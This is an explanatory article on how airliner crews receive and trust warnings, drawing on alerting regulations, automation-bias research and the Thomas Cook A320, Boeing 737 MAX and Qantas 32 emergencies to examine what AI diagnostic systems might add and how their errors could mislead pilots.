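# Trust in AI Warning Systems During Aircraft Emergencies

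## How airliners warn their crews, and what AI would add

An AI warning system detects or interprets trouble in flight and alerts the crew, using software built at least partly by machine learning. Airliners have carried simpler warning equipment for decades. Engineers decide in advance which sensor reading triggers which message, and an onboard computer applies their rules. This works well for a single failure but less well when one failure causes others. On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, a burst engine left the crew with dozens of messages to work through. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, a single bad sensor signal set off several alerts at once.

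An AI system could in principle analyze all the messages together, identify the failure that caused them and advise the crew what to do. The crew would often have no time to check the advice and would have to decide whether to follow it largely on trust. How much that matters depends on what help the crew already has.

### The two pilots

Airliners fly with two pilots, whose work is strictly divided. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described their roles in a November 2015 safety alert, *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*. At any moment one pilot is the pilot flying, who manages the aircraft's path, speed and height and stays engaged in that task even when the autopilot is on. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, follows air traffic control, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary.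 The pilot flying hands over control aloud before doing anything distracting.

In an emergency, the pilot monitoring does most of the reading. The FAA's guidance on procedures, *AC 120-71B*, advises that only one pilot at a time should be head-down while the aircraft is moving. Any new source of advice competes for that pilot's attention.

### Alerts and the rule that governs them

An alert is any signal that calls the crew's attention to a condition. The NASA study *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes alerts from cues, such as the smell of smoke or a needle in an unusual position, which inform pilots but were not designed to attract their attention. It traces 23 ways that ten kinds of trouble can arise on five aircraft types. In one of the 23, a fire behind the cabin walls, the pilots at first get neither an alert nor a cue.

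*14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* has governed crew alerts on large aircraft in the United States since January 2011. The FAA adopted it through a final rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which brought the American standard into line with the European one. The regulation sorts alerts by how fast the crew must notice and respond. The last column of the table gives the nearest level on the Airbus A320, from Berman and colleagues.

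| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | Nearest A320 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once, act at once | Red | Level 3, repeating chime |
| Caution | Notice at once, act afterwards | Amber or yellow | Level 2, single chime |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps act afterwards | Any except red or green | Level 1, amber, no sound |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Every alert must give the crew what they need to identify the condition and determine the right action, if there is one, and it must stop when the condition ends. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and unnecessary alerts. The requirement most relevant to multiple failures is that alerts must be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" in all foreseeable conditions, which the FAA text expressly says include several alerts occurring at once.

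An advisory circular, also called *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), describes one accepted way to comply. Only one sound should play at a time, though a more urgent one may interrupt it. When several messages of the same level are displayed, the crew must be able to find the newest or the most urgent. Designers may combine several consequential alerts into a single higher-level one. The alert should lead the crew to the correct checklist, and if several checklists are open, the crew should easily see which comes first. These guidelines concern order and legibility, so a display can meet them and still leave the crew to work out why six systems have failed within a minute.

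### The message list and the checklist

On most modern airliners, alerts appear as lines of text on a central screen. Airbus calls its system ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitor), while Boeing and several other makers use EICAS (engine indication and crew alerting system). Both are conventional, rule-based systems, but they divide the work between machine and pilot differently.

On the A320, as Berman and colleagues describe it, the screen shows the title of the failure with the corrective steps beneath it. Failures appear in an order that Airbus has set in advance, based on how serious their consequences are. Each step disappears once it is finished. If a more serious failure occurs while the crew is working through a list, its steps replace the ones on the screen, and the rest of the old list returns afterwards. The Boeing 777 groups messages by severity, with the newest on top,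 and the pilot presses a button to bring up the checklist on a separate screen. If several alerts are active, the button brings up a menu of checklists grouped by severity, and the pilot chooses one. The Boeing 737, an older design, has no such list. A light in front of the pilots directs them to an overhead panel, where another light marks the specific fault.

Some of these systems already do a little diagnosis. When an engine stops, its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply stop with it, and a well-designed system shows one "engine failure" message instead of four or five. Berman and colleagues call this an umbrella message. It works because an engineer foresaw that chain of failures and wrote a rule for it.

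A checklist is a fixed list of actions that helps the crew remember the steps and do them in order. Usually one pilot reads and the other confirms. Common errors listed by the FAA include completing the wrong checklist, having difficulty finding the right one, and missing a step after an interruption.

### One failure, from sensor to landing

NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues* describes what happens when an A320 in cruise loses the fluid from its green hydraulic system, one of three that move parts such as the control surfaces and landing gear. When the reservoir holds less than 3.5 litres, a single chime sounds and an amber caution appears on the ECAM screen with its procedure. The master caution light comes on as pressure falls, a diagram of the hydraulic system replaces the existing display on the lower screen, and a fault light shows on the overhead panel. Further cautions follow as the pressure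 drops and as the power transfer unit, which lets one hydraulic system pressurise another, fails. ECAM indents these beneath the first message to mark them as consequences.

SmartCockpit's *A340 ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for larger Airbus types, describes the crew's set routine. The first pilot to notice the warning cancels the light and reads out the title of the failure. The pilot flying keeps flying, takes over the radio and orders "ECAM actions". The other pilot carries out the steps. Before doing anything irreversible or using a guarded control, that pilot puts a hand on the control and waits for the pilot flying to confirm. They then review the system diagram and finally a status page that lists what no longer works.

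The procedure does not restore the lost hydraulic fluid. The aircraft will need more runway, the landing gear must drop by gravity and cannot be retracted again, and the automatic brakes and one thrust reverser will not work. NASA notes that ECAM does not fully describe some of these consequences, so the pilots must recall them and apply judgment.

In April 2014, a Thomas Cook A320 carrying 179 passengers from Brussels to Tenerife lost oil pressure in engine 1. The crew shut the engine down over the Atlantic and turned towards Bordeaux. Nine minutes after the oil warning, they received a caution for low fluid in the yellow hydraulic system. *Low oil pressure on one engine in cruise, diversion, dual hydraulic failure* (2016), a report by the French investigators, BEA, lists the four checklist steps: switch off the power transfer unit, switch off the engine-driven pump, switch off the electric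 pump, and monitor the brake pressure. The pilot monitoring did the first and stopped. A message from the airline asking them to go to Toulouse instead had interrupted the procedure, and the crew also told investigators that they had held back deliberately. The green system's pump ran off the engine they had shut down, so if they switched off the yellow pumps as well, they might lose both systems.

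They still lost both on the runway and stopped without nosewheel steering. Nobody was hurt. The BEA accepted that completing the checklist would also have led to a dual hydraulic failure, but one that procedures and training covered. After the partial checklist, the same failure could happen at any time, including seconds before touchdown. The captain had foreseen this and had the co-pilot prepare the procedure. The low-fluid caution and its checklist were correct. The difficulty was that the crew had to work out how two failures affected each other while handling a stopped engine and a change of destination.

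### Alerts that allow only seconds

The FAA circular provides a separate class of alert, the time-critical warning, for dangers that leave pilots no time to read a list. These warnings have their own voice or tone and their own display directly in front of each pilot. They usually have no checklist, because pilots learn the response in training.

The terrain awareness and warning system helps prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Its predecessor reacted to height and rate of descent. The current version combines such data with satellite position and a database of terrain and obstacles to predict conflicts, as Airbus' *Safety Innovation #3* (2022) explains. Its look-ahead alerts come 30 to 120 seconds before the conflict, according to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* from the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA). The traffic collision avoidance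 system warns of other aircraft in two stages, according to FAA briefing slides (2012). A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and helps the pilots find the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes at 15 to 35 seconds and gives them vertical guidance to follow.

Pilots are supposed to obey a "pull up" warning without asking why. SKYbrary's *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning* (2025) says the response should be "rapid and instinctive" and that pilots should not assume the alert might be false. Data that Darby (2012) reported for the Flight Safety Foundation show that pilots most often respond to terrain alerts within two seconds. So airline crews already follow machine advice that they cannot check. But that advice concerns only one hazard and calls for one practised manoeuvre, and SKYbrary says the system's reliability depends on an up-to-date database and accurate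 position data, which people can verify on the ground.

### What an AI system could add

Sometimes several systems fail and the crew has a few minutes to respond, which is more time than a two-second terrain warning allows but less than an unhurried checklist does. In these cases, an AI system might help in four ways.

AI could detect a pattern across systems before any single reading crosses its alert threshold. For example, a reservoir slowly losing fluid and a pump running slightly hot may together indicate a problem before either would trigger a message.

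An AI system could identify the primary fault, the failure that set off the others. The umbrella message already does this for chains of failures that an engineer specified in advance. A learned system might also do it for other combinations.

AI could find the right procedure or show where two procedures conflict. For the 2014 crew, that would have meant comparing a dual hydraulic failure right away, with time to prepare, with a possible one later, at a moment they could not choose.

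AI could also advise on where to land. Present displays give only limited guidance. In the SmartCockpit slides, a red LAND ASAP means landing at the next suitable airport, and an amber one means assessing the situation and considering a suitable airport. The crew then looks up a coefficient for the failure and multiplies the normal landing distance by it. A coefficient of 1.2, for example, turns 1,500 metres into 1,800. The crew must also account for weather and runway length. A computer could do all this for every airport within reach in a moment. The choice still requires judgment, and Airbus told pilots in *Compliance to operational procedures* (2007) that "procedures do not decide on behalf of the crew", even under a red LAND ASAP.

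"AI" covers quite different machines here, and they go wrong in different ways.

A trained classifier learns from many flight recordings, each labelled with the fault that was present. In flight it reads the same sensors and scores every fault on its list, usually so that the scores add up to one. For a falling reservoir level, it might give 0.85 to a leak, 0.10 to a broken level sensor and 0.05 to a failed pump (these figures are invented). It is fast, and engineers can test it on thousands of cases. But the list is fixed, so unless the designers have added a "none of these" option, the classifier will identify a fault missing from the list as one of the faults on it, sometimes with a high score. Real multiple failures are also rare, so much of the training data would have to come from simulators.

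Another approach compares the flight with past accidents and incidents. The program searches a library for the cases most similar in features such as phase of flight, systems lost and weather. It might show a crew with one engine stopped and a hydraulic leak on the other side the Thomas Cook flight and what happened next. Pilots can judge a case like that for themselves if they have a minute to read it. However, the program can pick a misleading case, because faults with different causes can produce nearly all the same messages.

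A large language model is an AI model, trained on text, that can answer questions and operate software tools. Without needing a fixed list of faults, it could read the alert messages, search the manuals, run the landing-distance calculation and explain the options in ordinary sentences. But it can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a pilot in a hurry would struggle to tell them apart. Designers can combine the approaches, for instance by having a classifier identify the fault and a language model explain it, but if the classifier is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too.

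### What exists in late 2026

AI has gone furthest in light aircraft. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies with products on the way for cockpits of all kinds, and found some of those for general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) already on sale. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards and help avoid collisions. Merlin Pilot offers a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight as a later aim. Merlin is also looking at larger aircraft. *Merlin et IAI s'associent pour imaginer des systèmes de vol autonomes* (Le Journal de l'Aviation, August 2026) reported its partnership with IAI, the Israeli aerospace company, on AI-based autonomous flight for cargo aircraft. Detecting hazards outside an aircraft and flying it are different tasks from working out which of its systems has failed.

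For airliners, the work is still research. In 2023 Airbus launched a demonstrator called Optimate, an A350 cockpit mounted on a road vehicle. According to *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026), it includes protection against collisions and runway incursions, and a virtual assistant that interprets air traffic control clearances. In May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral that covers everything from initial design to on-board capabilities, according to the announcement carried in European Security & Defence's *Airbus partners with Mistral AI* (2026). The early targets are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). In August, Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits*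 (2026) described the company's cockpit AI as "far from commercial certification".

Two other projects come closer to advising a crew in difficulty. In the EU-funded JARVIS project, pilots flew simulated flights with a digital assistant called AIR-DA while researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their decisions. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that the pilots afterwards gave feedback on how much they trusted it. The project is aimed at flights with only one pilot at the controls for part or all of the journey, when no colleague would be there to confirm a step.

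The other is FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial. It organises operational information for the crew, compares their options and points out what is uncertain. Kairós says that the software lets the crew trace its reasoning and leaves the decision with the pilot. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The agency has yet to reply to public comments on its first proposed rules for AI.

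## What it means to trust a warning

In the JARVIS trials, researchers asked pilots how much they trusted a digital assistant. One pilot might judge how good its advice was, another might recall how often they had followed it, and a third might say that the procedure left them no choice. Only the first answer is about trust as automation researchers commonly use the word.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

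A crew needs to trust a warning only when they are uncertain whether it is correct. If a display reports that an engine has stopped, and the pilots have felt the aircraft swing and can see the engine's speed falling to zero, they already know. Trust also has consequences only when the crew is vulnerable. If a system predicts which cabin light will fail next, the flight continues the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Lee and See trace the element of vulnerability to the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control them.

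An engine-fire alert makes the crew vulnerable whatever they decide. If they shut the engine down and there is no fire, they lose thrust they may need, but if they leave it running and there is a fire, the fire may spread.

Lee and See add that trust matters less in stable work that procedures cover, and more when people cannot fully understand a machine and no procedure fits. Trust should therefore matter less in a single failure with its own checklist than in two failures whose checklists interfere with each other, as on the Thomas Cook flight.

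### Trust, trustworthiness and what pilots do

A crew's trust in a warning system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves that trust, whatever the crew feels about it. The history of terrain warnings shows that the two can change separately. *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023) describes the first ground proximity warning systems, which the United States made mandatory for large aircraft in 1974. The paper classes them as a narrow form of AI, though they worked by fixed rules. They could measure only the ground directly beneath the aircraft, so they were poor at predicting a mountain ahead. Pilots did not fully trust them in the 1970s and 1980s, with good reason. The look-ahead version introduced in the 1990s removed this blind spot, and late responses became less common.

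A crew can also depend on a system they neither trust nor distrust, because they do not know it exists. Boeing's first training manual for the 737 MAX did not describe MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both accidents, but pilots were still exposed to its failures.

Trust is also separate from behaviour. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot believes that a system has usually been right, feels confident in it, decides to follow its next diagnosis and then does so. A pilot's confidence in their own judgment, a high workload or a lack of time can prevent the last step. A pilot may trust advice completely and never act on it because a radio call interrupts.

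The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two forms of the behaviour itself. Compliance means doing what an alert calls for, and reliance means carrying on as normal while there is no alert. Because Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots, three test pilots and one former airline pilot. One expressed reliance on silence, remarking that if any value were abnormal, "there would be a warning anyway". That reliance would have failed in the hidden cabin fire that Berman and colleagues describe, which sets off no alert at first.

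A pilot may act on a warning system's alerts without relying on its silence, or the reverse. One pilot may act on every alert but keep scanning the gauges in case the system misses a failure. Another may check the gauges only after an alert, and then question it closely. False alarms and missed failures can therefore damage trust in different ways. A pilot who relies on silence is also less likely to notice a missed failure in time, because nothing prompts them to look.

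Crews may also respond to a warning they do not fully trust because a rule requires it. Miller and colleagues note that crews eventually had a legal duty to respond to ground proximity warnings, which they had not wholly trusted. An observer who counted responses would have recorded high compliance and might have inferred high trust. Researchers therefore try to measure attitude and behaviour separately, as in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment on avoiding collisions between simulated drones.

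### When trust and the facts disagree

A crew may trust or distrust a system that is right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The crew trusts it** | A terrain warning sounds near high ground and the pilots climb at once. | A fire message appears without a fire and the pilots shut down a healthy engine. |
| **The crew distrusts it** | A terrain warning sounds near high ground, but the pilots blame a faulty database and keep descending. | A fire message appears without a fire. The pilots check the other indications, find nothing and leave the engine running. |

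Lee and See describe two harmful outcomes. Misuse occurs when people rely on automation that does not merit it, and disuse occurs when they reject automation that would have helped.

A pilot's trust in a warning system is well judged if it rises and falls with the quality of the system. A single event is little evidence of this, because a pilot who dismisses every alert will still be right whenever an alert is false, and one who believes every alert will do well until the system makes its first serious error, which in an airliner may take years.

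### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches the system's capability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Jonker, Tielman and their colleagues reviewed research on appropriate trust in AI and found no single definition of the term. But Lee and See's account has the advantage of separating several ways trust can be wrong.

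A pilot's trust may have poor resolution, meaning that it differs little between an excellent system and a mediocre one. Trust may also lack functional specificity, so that the pilot trusts or distrusts the whole system instead of its separate functions. Or it may lack temporal specificity, so that it follows the system's long-term record and does not adjust when circumstances change what the system can do.

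The last of these causes the most trouble in an emergency. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI warning system correctly identifies the fault in 98% of single failures but only 60% of multiple failures, and that 95% of events are single failures. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 96%. A pilot who expects it to be right 96% of the time is well calibrated overall, but trusts it far too much when several aircraft systems fail together, because the warning system is then right only 60% of the time. Almost all of the pilot's experience with it supports the higher figure, because that experience comes mostly from single failures.

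To do better, the pilot would need to know that performance drops in multiple failures, recognise that this is one, and adjust in time. Pilots may refuse to try this during an emergency. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees explained the underlying difficulty: you can talk to a young co-pilot to find out what to expect, but how does an AI "tell how good it is?"

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that could help. Performance is what the system has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A crew might know that a diagnostic system has a good record, that it compares pressure readings across three hydraulic systems, and that its designers meant it for leaks and pump failures but not for damage from a burst engine. The crew could not learn that limit from the record alone. Trust based on only one kind of information also tends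 to be fragile, according to Lee and See, so a pilot who knows only the record may lose all confidence after one bad error.

### Three hard cases

A pilot hears "pull up", suspects a false alert and climbs anyway because the procedure requires it. The pilot is complying without trusting the alert, though they may well trust the people who wrote the procedure. Complying is still rational. Suppose the pilot puts the chance of real danger at one in ten. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and means a second approach, while hitting a hillside kills everyone aboard. If the crash is a thousand times worse than the unnecessary climb, climbing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand. The pilot's estimate is well above that, so it is consistent to doubt the warning and still obey it.

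Doubt deserves more weight when following a false warning and ignoring a true one are both serious mistakes, as with shutting down an engine. Pilots also see more room for judgment in these cases. One of the four pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that in a complex situation the captain decides what is right, whatever the regulations prescribe. A more practical explanation from the same interviews is that each checklist step should produce an expected reaction from the aircraft, so a crew can begin with some trust, watch for those reactions, and discover partway through that the checklist does not fit.

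A pilot may follow an AI system's advice because the regulator has certified the system and following it will be easy to defend in court. Lee and See define trust in relation to what a person wants to achieve, so whether this pilot trusts the system depends on the goal. The pilot may be confident that the system will protect them from blame but have no view on whether it will get the aircraft down safely. A certificate can also be a good reason for trust, however. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A pilot who reasons that way about a certified system does trust it. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the pilot would still follow the advice if no court could examine the decision.

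The third pilot believes an AI system when it reports trouble in the yellow hydraulic system, but not when it attributes the trouble to a leak. This is consistent, because detecting abnormal readings and working out their cause are different functions, and a system may be much better at the first. This pilot's trust has the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. They might tell the other pilot, start preparing for a longer landing and check the fluid level, but hold off on any step that only makes sense if there is a leak. They could not accurately rate their trust in the system with a single number from one to seven, because their trust differs between the two functions.

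### Automation bias and the false engine fire

All three of these pilots have thought about the advice, but people often follow automation without thinking. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut and stop actively looking for information. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the automation did not report it, which is misplaced reliance on silence. A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, which is misplaced compliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term more broadly to any tendency to rely too much on AI systems.

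Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five indications of an engine fire were available besides the EICAS message. During the flight, the EICAS screen showed a warning for an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

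The questionnaire answers are evidence against reading this as a plain case of overtrust. When the pilots had time to think, they reported modest and sensible trust in a lone message. The simulator recorded compliance, which several things besides trust could have produced. The pilots may never have looked at the other indications, or they may have looked and given them too little weight. They had also practised responding to fire messages throughout their careers. Aviation Today raises the possibility of self-doubt, in which a pilot who has not followed events closely assumes that they missed something the computer did not.

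The pilots were also in a simulator, where neither a fire nor shutting down the wrong engine could hurt anyone, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust was largely missing. The result is strong evidence that pilots who know they should cross-check a message may not do it, but much weaker evidence about how far they trusted the system.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more. Outside pressure to justify a decision, such as the prospect of a court case, may therefore not make pilots check their gauges.

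An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, separates belief from behaviour more clearly. In it, 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

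Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the same screen had gauges that were always correct. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when its instructions were correct 94% of the time.

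Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly 88.67% of the time across all 100 events, compared with 83.68% for students without it. The aid improved responses across many ordinary events but made them worse in the few where it failed.

Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy tended to make more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt that it took responsibility off them. Skitka's text and table contradict each other on whether students who thought the aid more reliable erred more often. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, assign the central role in such errors to attention, which would explain how people can follow an aid they rate poorly. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone careless, either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of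 complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

Skitka places the 1998 pilot study among research on people making decisions alone, whereas an airline crew has a second pilot who should confirm a shutdown. To test whether a second person reduces errors, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although the "co-pilots" were students who also had to solve multiplication problems. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias to participants beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on the events they missed when the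 aid did not alert them.

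## How one fault becomes many alerts

In Skitka's experiment, students who doubted the automated aid could check it against gauges that were always right. Pilots may not be able to do this when several things go wrong at once, because the instruments they would use to check an alert may depend on the same faulty part as the alert itself. "Multiple failures" can mean three different situations, and how much the crew can still check depends on which one they are in.

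In a failure cascade, one part fails and causes the other problems. The affected systems may be healthy, but they have lost a supply they need or are using incorrect data. Widespread damage occurs when a single event, such as an engine bursting, physically breaks many systems at once. Coincident faults are unrelated but happen on the same flight, as the oil and hydraulic faults on the Thomas Cook flight apparently did.

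In a cascade, the crew gains most by finding the primary fault, or at least the action that stops it spreading. After widespread damage, knowing what still works helps the crew more than naming the cause. When separate faults occur together, the danger comes from how their checklists interact.

A cascade is often the best first guess because one fault is usually much more likely than several unrelated faults at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and that separate faults in the stall warning, the airspeed display and the trim motor are each equally rare. If the three faults are unrelated, all of them will occur together on one flight in 10¹⁵. If the one sensor can cause all three symptoms, they will appear together on about one flight in 100,000, so the single cause is ten billion times more likely. A pilot can reason this way only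 if they know that the three systems share a sensor. The calculation also fails when an engine bursts, because the resulting faults are real and separate but not independent.

Engineers cannot prepare for every combination of failures. A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Manufacturers concentrate on the combinations that could be hazardous or catastrophic.

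### How a fault spreads

Aircraft systems share electrical and hydraulic supplies. An engine's generator powers computers and other pumps, while fluid from its hydraulic pump moves the control surfaces, landing gear and brakes. When a supply fails, every system that uses it stops or falls back on a reserve, and each may raise its own alert. The crew-alerting system ranks these alerts by urgency, not by cause, so a serious consequence can appear above the less urgent fault that produced it.

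Wrong sensor data spread differently. A monitor can detect that a brake has stopped working for lack of hydraulic pressure, but a computer that receives a wrong number may work perfectly and still produce a wrong result. Airliners carry duplicate sensors to guard against this, but when two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. With three, a computer can reject the one that differs from the other two, unless the same cause has affected two of them.

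The crew has to work all this out while flying. Emergencies raise workload and require skills that pilots rarely get to practise. According to research reviewed in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), competing alerts can also narrow pilots' attention and lead them to respond late or in the wrong order. Some faults also make the aircraft harder to control, which leaves the crew less attention for understanding the fault.

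### One wrong sensor: Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB took part in both investigations and used the preliminary reports from them to trace how one bad reading appeared to the pilots as several different problems.

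The reading was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX measures it with one sensor on each side. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right for the whole flight. On Ethiopian 302, the left reading climbed to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59.2 degrees above the right.

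The wrong number first set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. On Lion Air 610, the captain's column began shaking as the nose lifted for take-off.

The faulty angle-of-attack reading also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the air pressure measurements from which they calculate both. The values on the left were lower than those on the right, so the crew received two more alerts, IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE.

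Finally, the faulty angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, this software pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, so it did not start until the crews had retracted them. MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds on Lion Air 610 and nine on Ethiopian 302. The pilots could interrupt or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

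The pilots therefore had a shaking control column, instruments that disagreed and a nose that kept dropping. The NTSB lists no alert that named the sensor, and each symptom suggested a different procedure.

Another crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They worked through three checklists: one for unreliable airspeed, one for the altitude disagreement and one for a runaway stabilizer, meaning a stabilizer that moves without a command. The last checklist involves two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. The captain used them to disconnect the trim, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker still going, and landed safely.

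That crew had found the action that stopped the chain of effects, but apparently not the primary fault. The captain told an engineer about the two disagreement alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system, all of which were effects of that fault. On the next flight, the left sensor was still reading 20 degrees too high.

The crew of Lion Air 610 asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which suggests they were trying to resolve the disagreement between their instruments. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted the flaps, the nose-down trim returned more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly for the last few movements.

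Ethiopian 302 is harder to explain as a failure of diagnosis. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded runaway-stabilizer procedure that described the effects of a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew using them. But by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, the automatic nose-down trim returned. A tool that named the right procedure would have helped this crew only if it had done so before the stabilizer moved so far.

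### What Boeing tested

Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it should not. Its safety analysis rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design requirements would be.

Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots would respond, moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the column. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate their response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the wrong sensor reading. The test therefore did not include the stick shaker or the two disagreement alerts.

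The problem was much easier to recognise in the simulator than in the accidents, because the simulator pilots faced it alone and had a familiar procedure for it, while the accident crews faced it among several others. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but on the accident flights the trim came in bursts, stopping when the pilots countered it and then resuming.

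FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Three flights cannot show how much of the crews' difficulty came from the alerts, since training, experience and the design itself also affect how pilots respond. But the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Developers who test an AI warning system on one symptom at a time could make the same mistake.

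### One burst engine: Qantas 32

Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people aboard. As the Airbus A380 climbed through 7,000 feet, its number 2 engine exploded. David Evans, a senior check captain on the flight deck, recalled in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 Engine Emergency* that it happened "without any warning". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traced the failure to a cracked oil pipe. Leaking oil caught fire inside the engine, and the heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc spun faster until it burst into three main pieces.

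Fragments tore through the left wing and the underside of the fuselage, damaging about 650 wires. Designers had routed the wiring for some backup systems separately, but the fragments took several paths and hit more than one route. The damage exceeded what the certification guidance for engine bursts had predicted. The table lists the main effects, some of which resulted from steps the crew took under procedures.

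| System | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hydraulics | Green system lost, less backup in the yellow system |
| Electricity | No generation from engines 1 and 2, one of four main networks lost |
| Flight controls | Slats on the front of the wings lost, ailerons and spoilers reduced |
| Engines | Automatic thrust lost, the three remaining engines in reduced control modes |
| Fuel | Leak from the left wing, limited transfer between tanks, no means of dumping fuel |
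| Gear and brakes | Normal gear extension lost, braking partly lost |
| Fire protection | One of two extinguishers lost on each of engines 1 and 2 |

The first ECAM message reported an overheating turbine in engine 2, and many more followed. The crew later recalled 17 groups of warnings and failed systems. Several groups, such as fuel and brakes, contained multiple messages.

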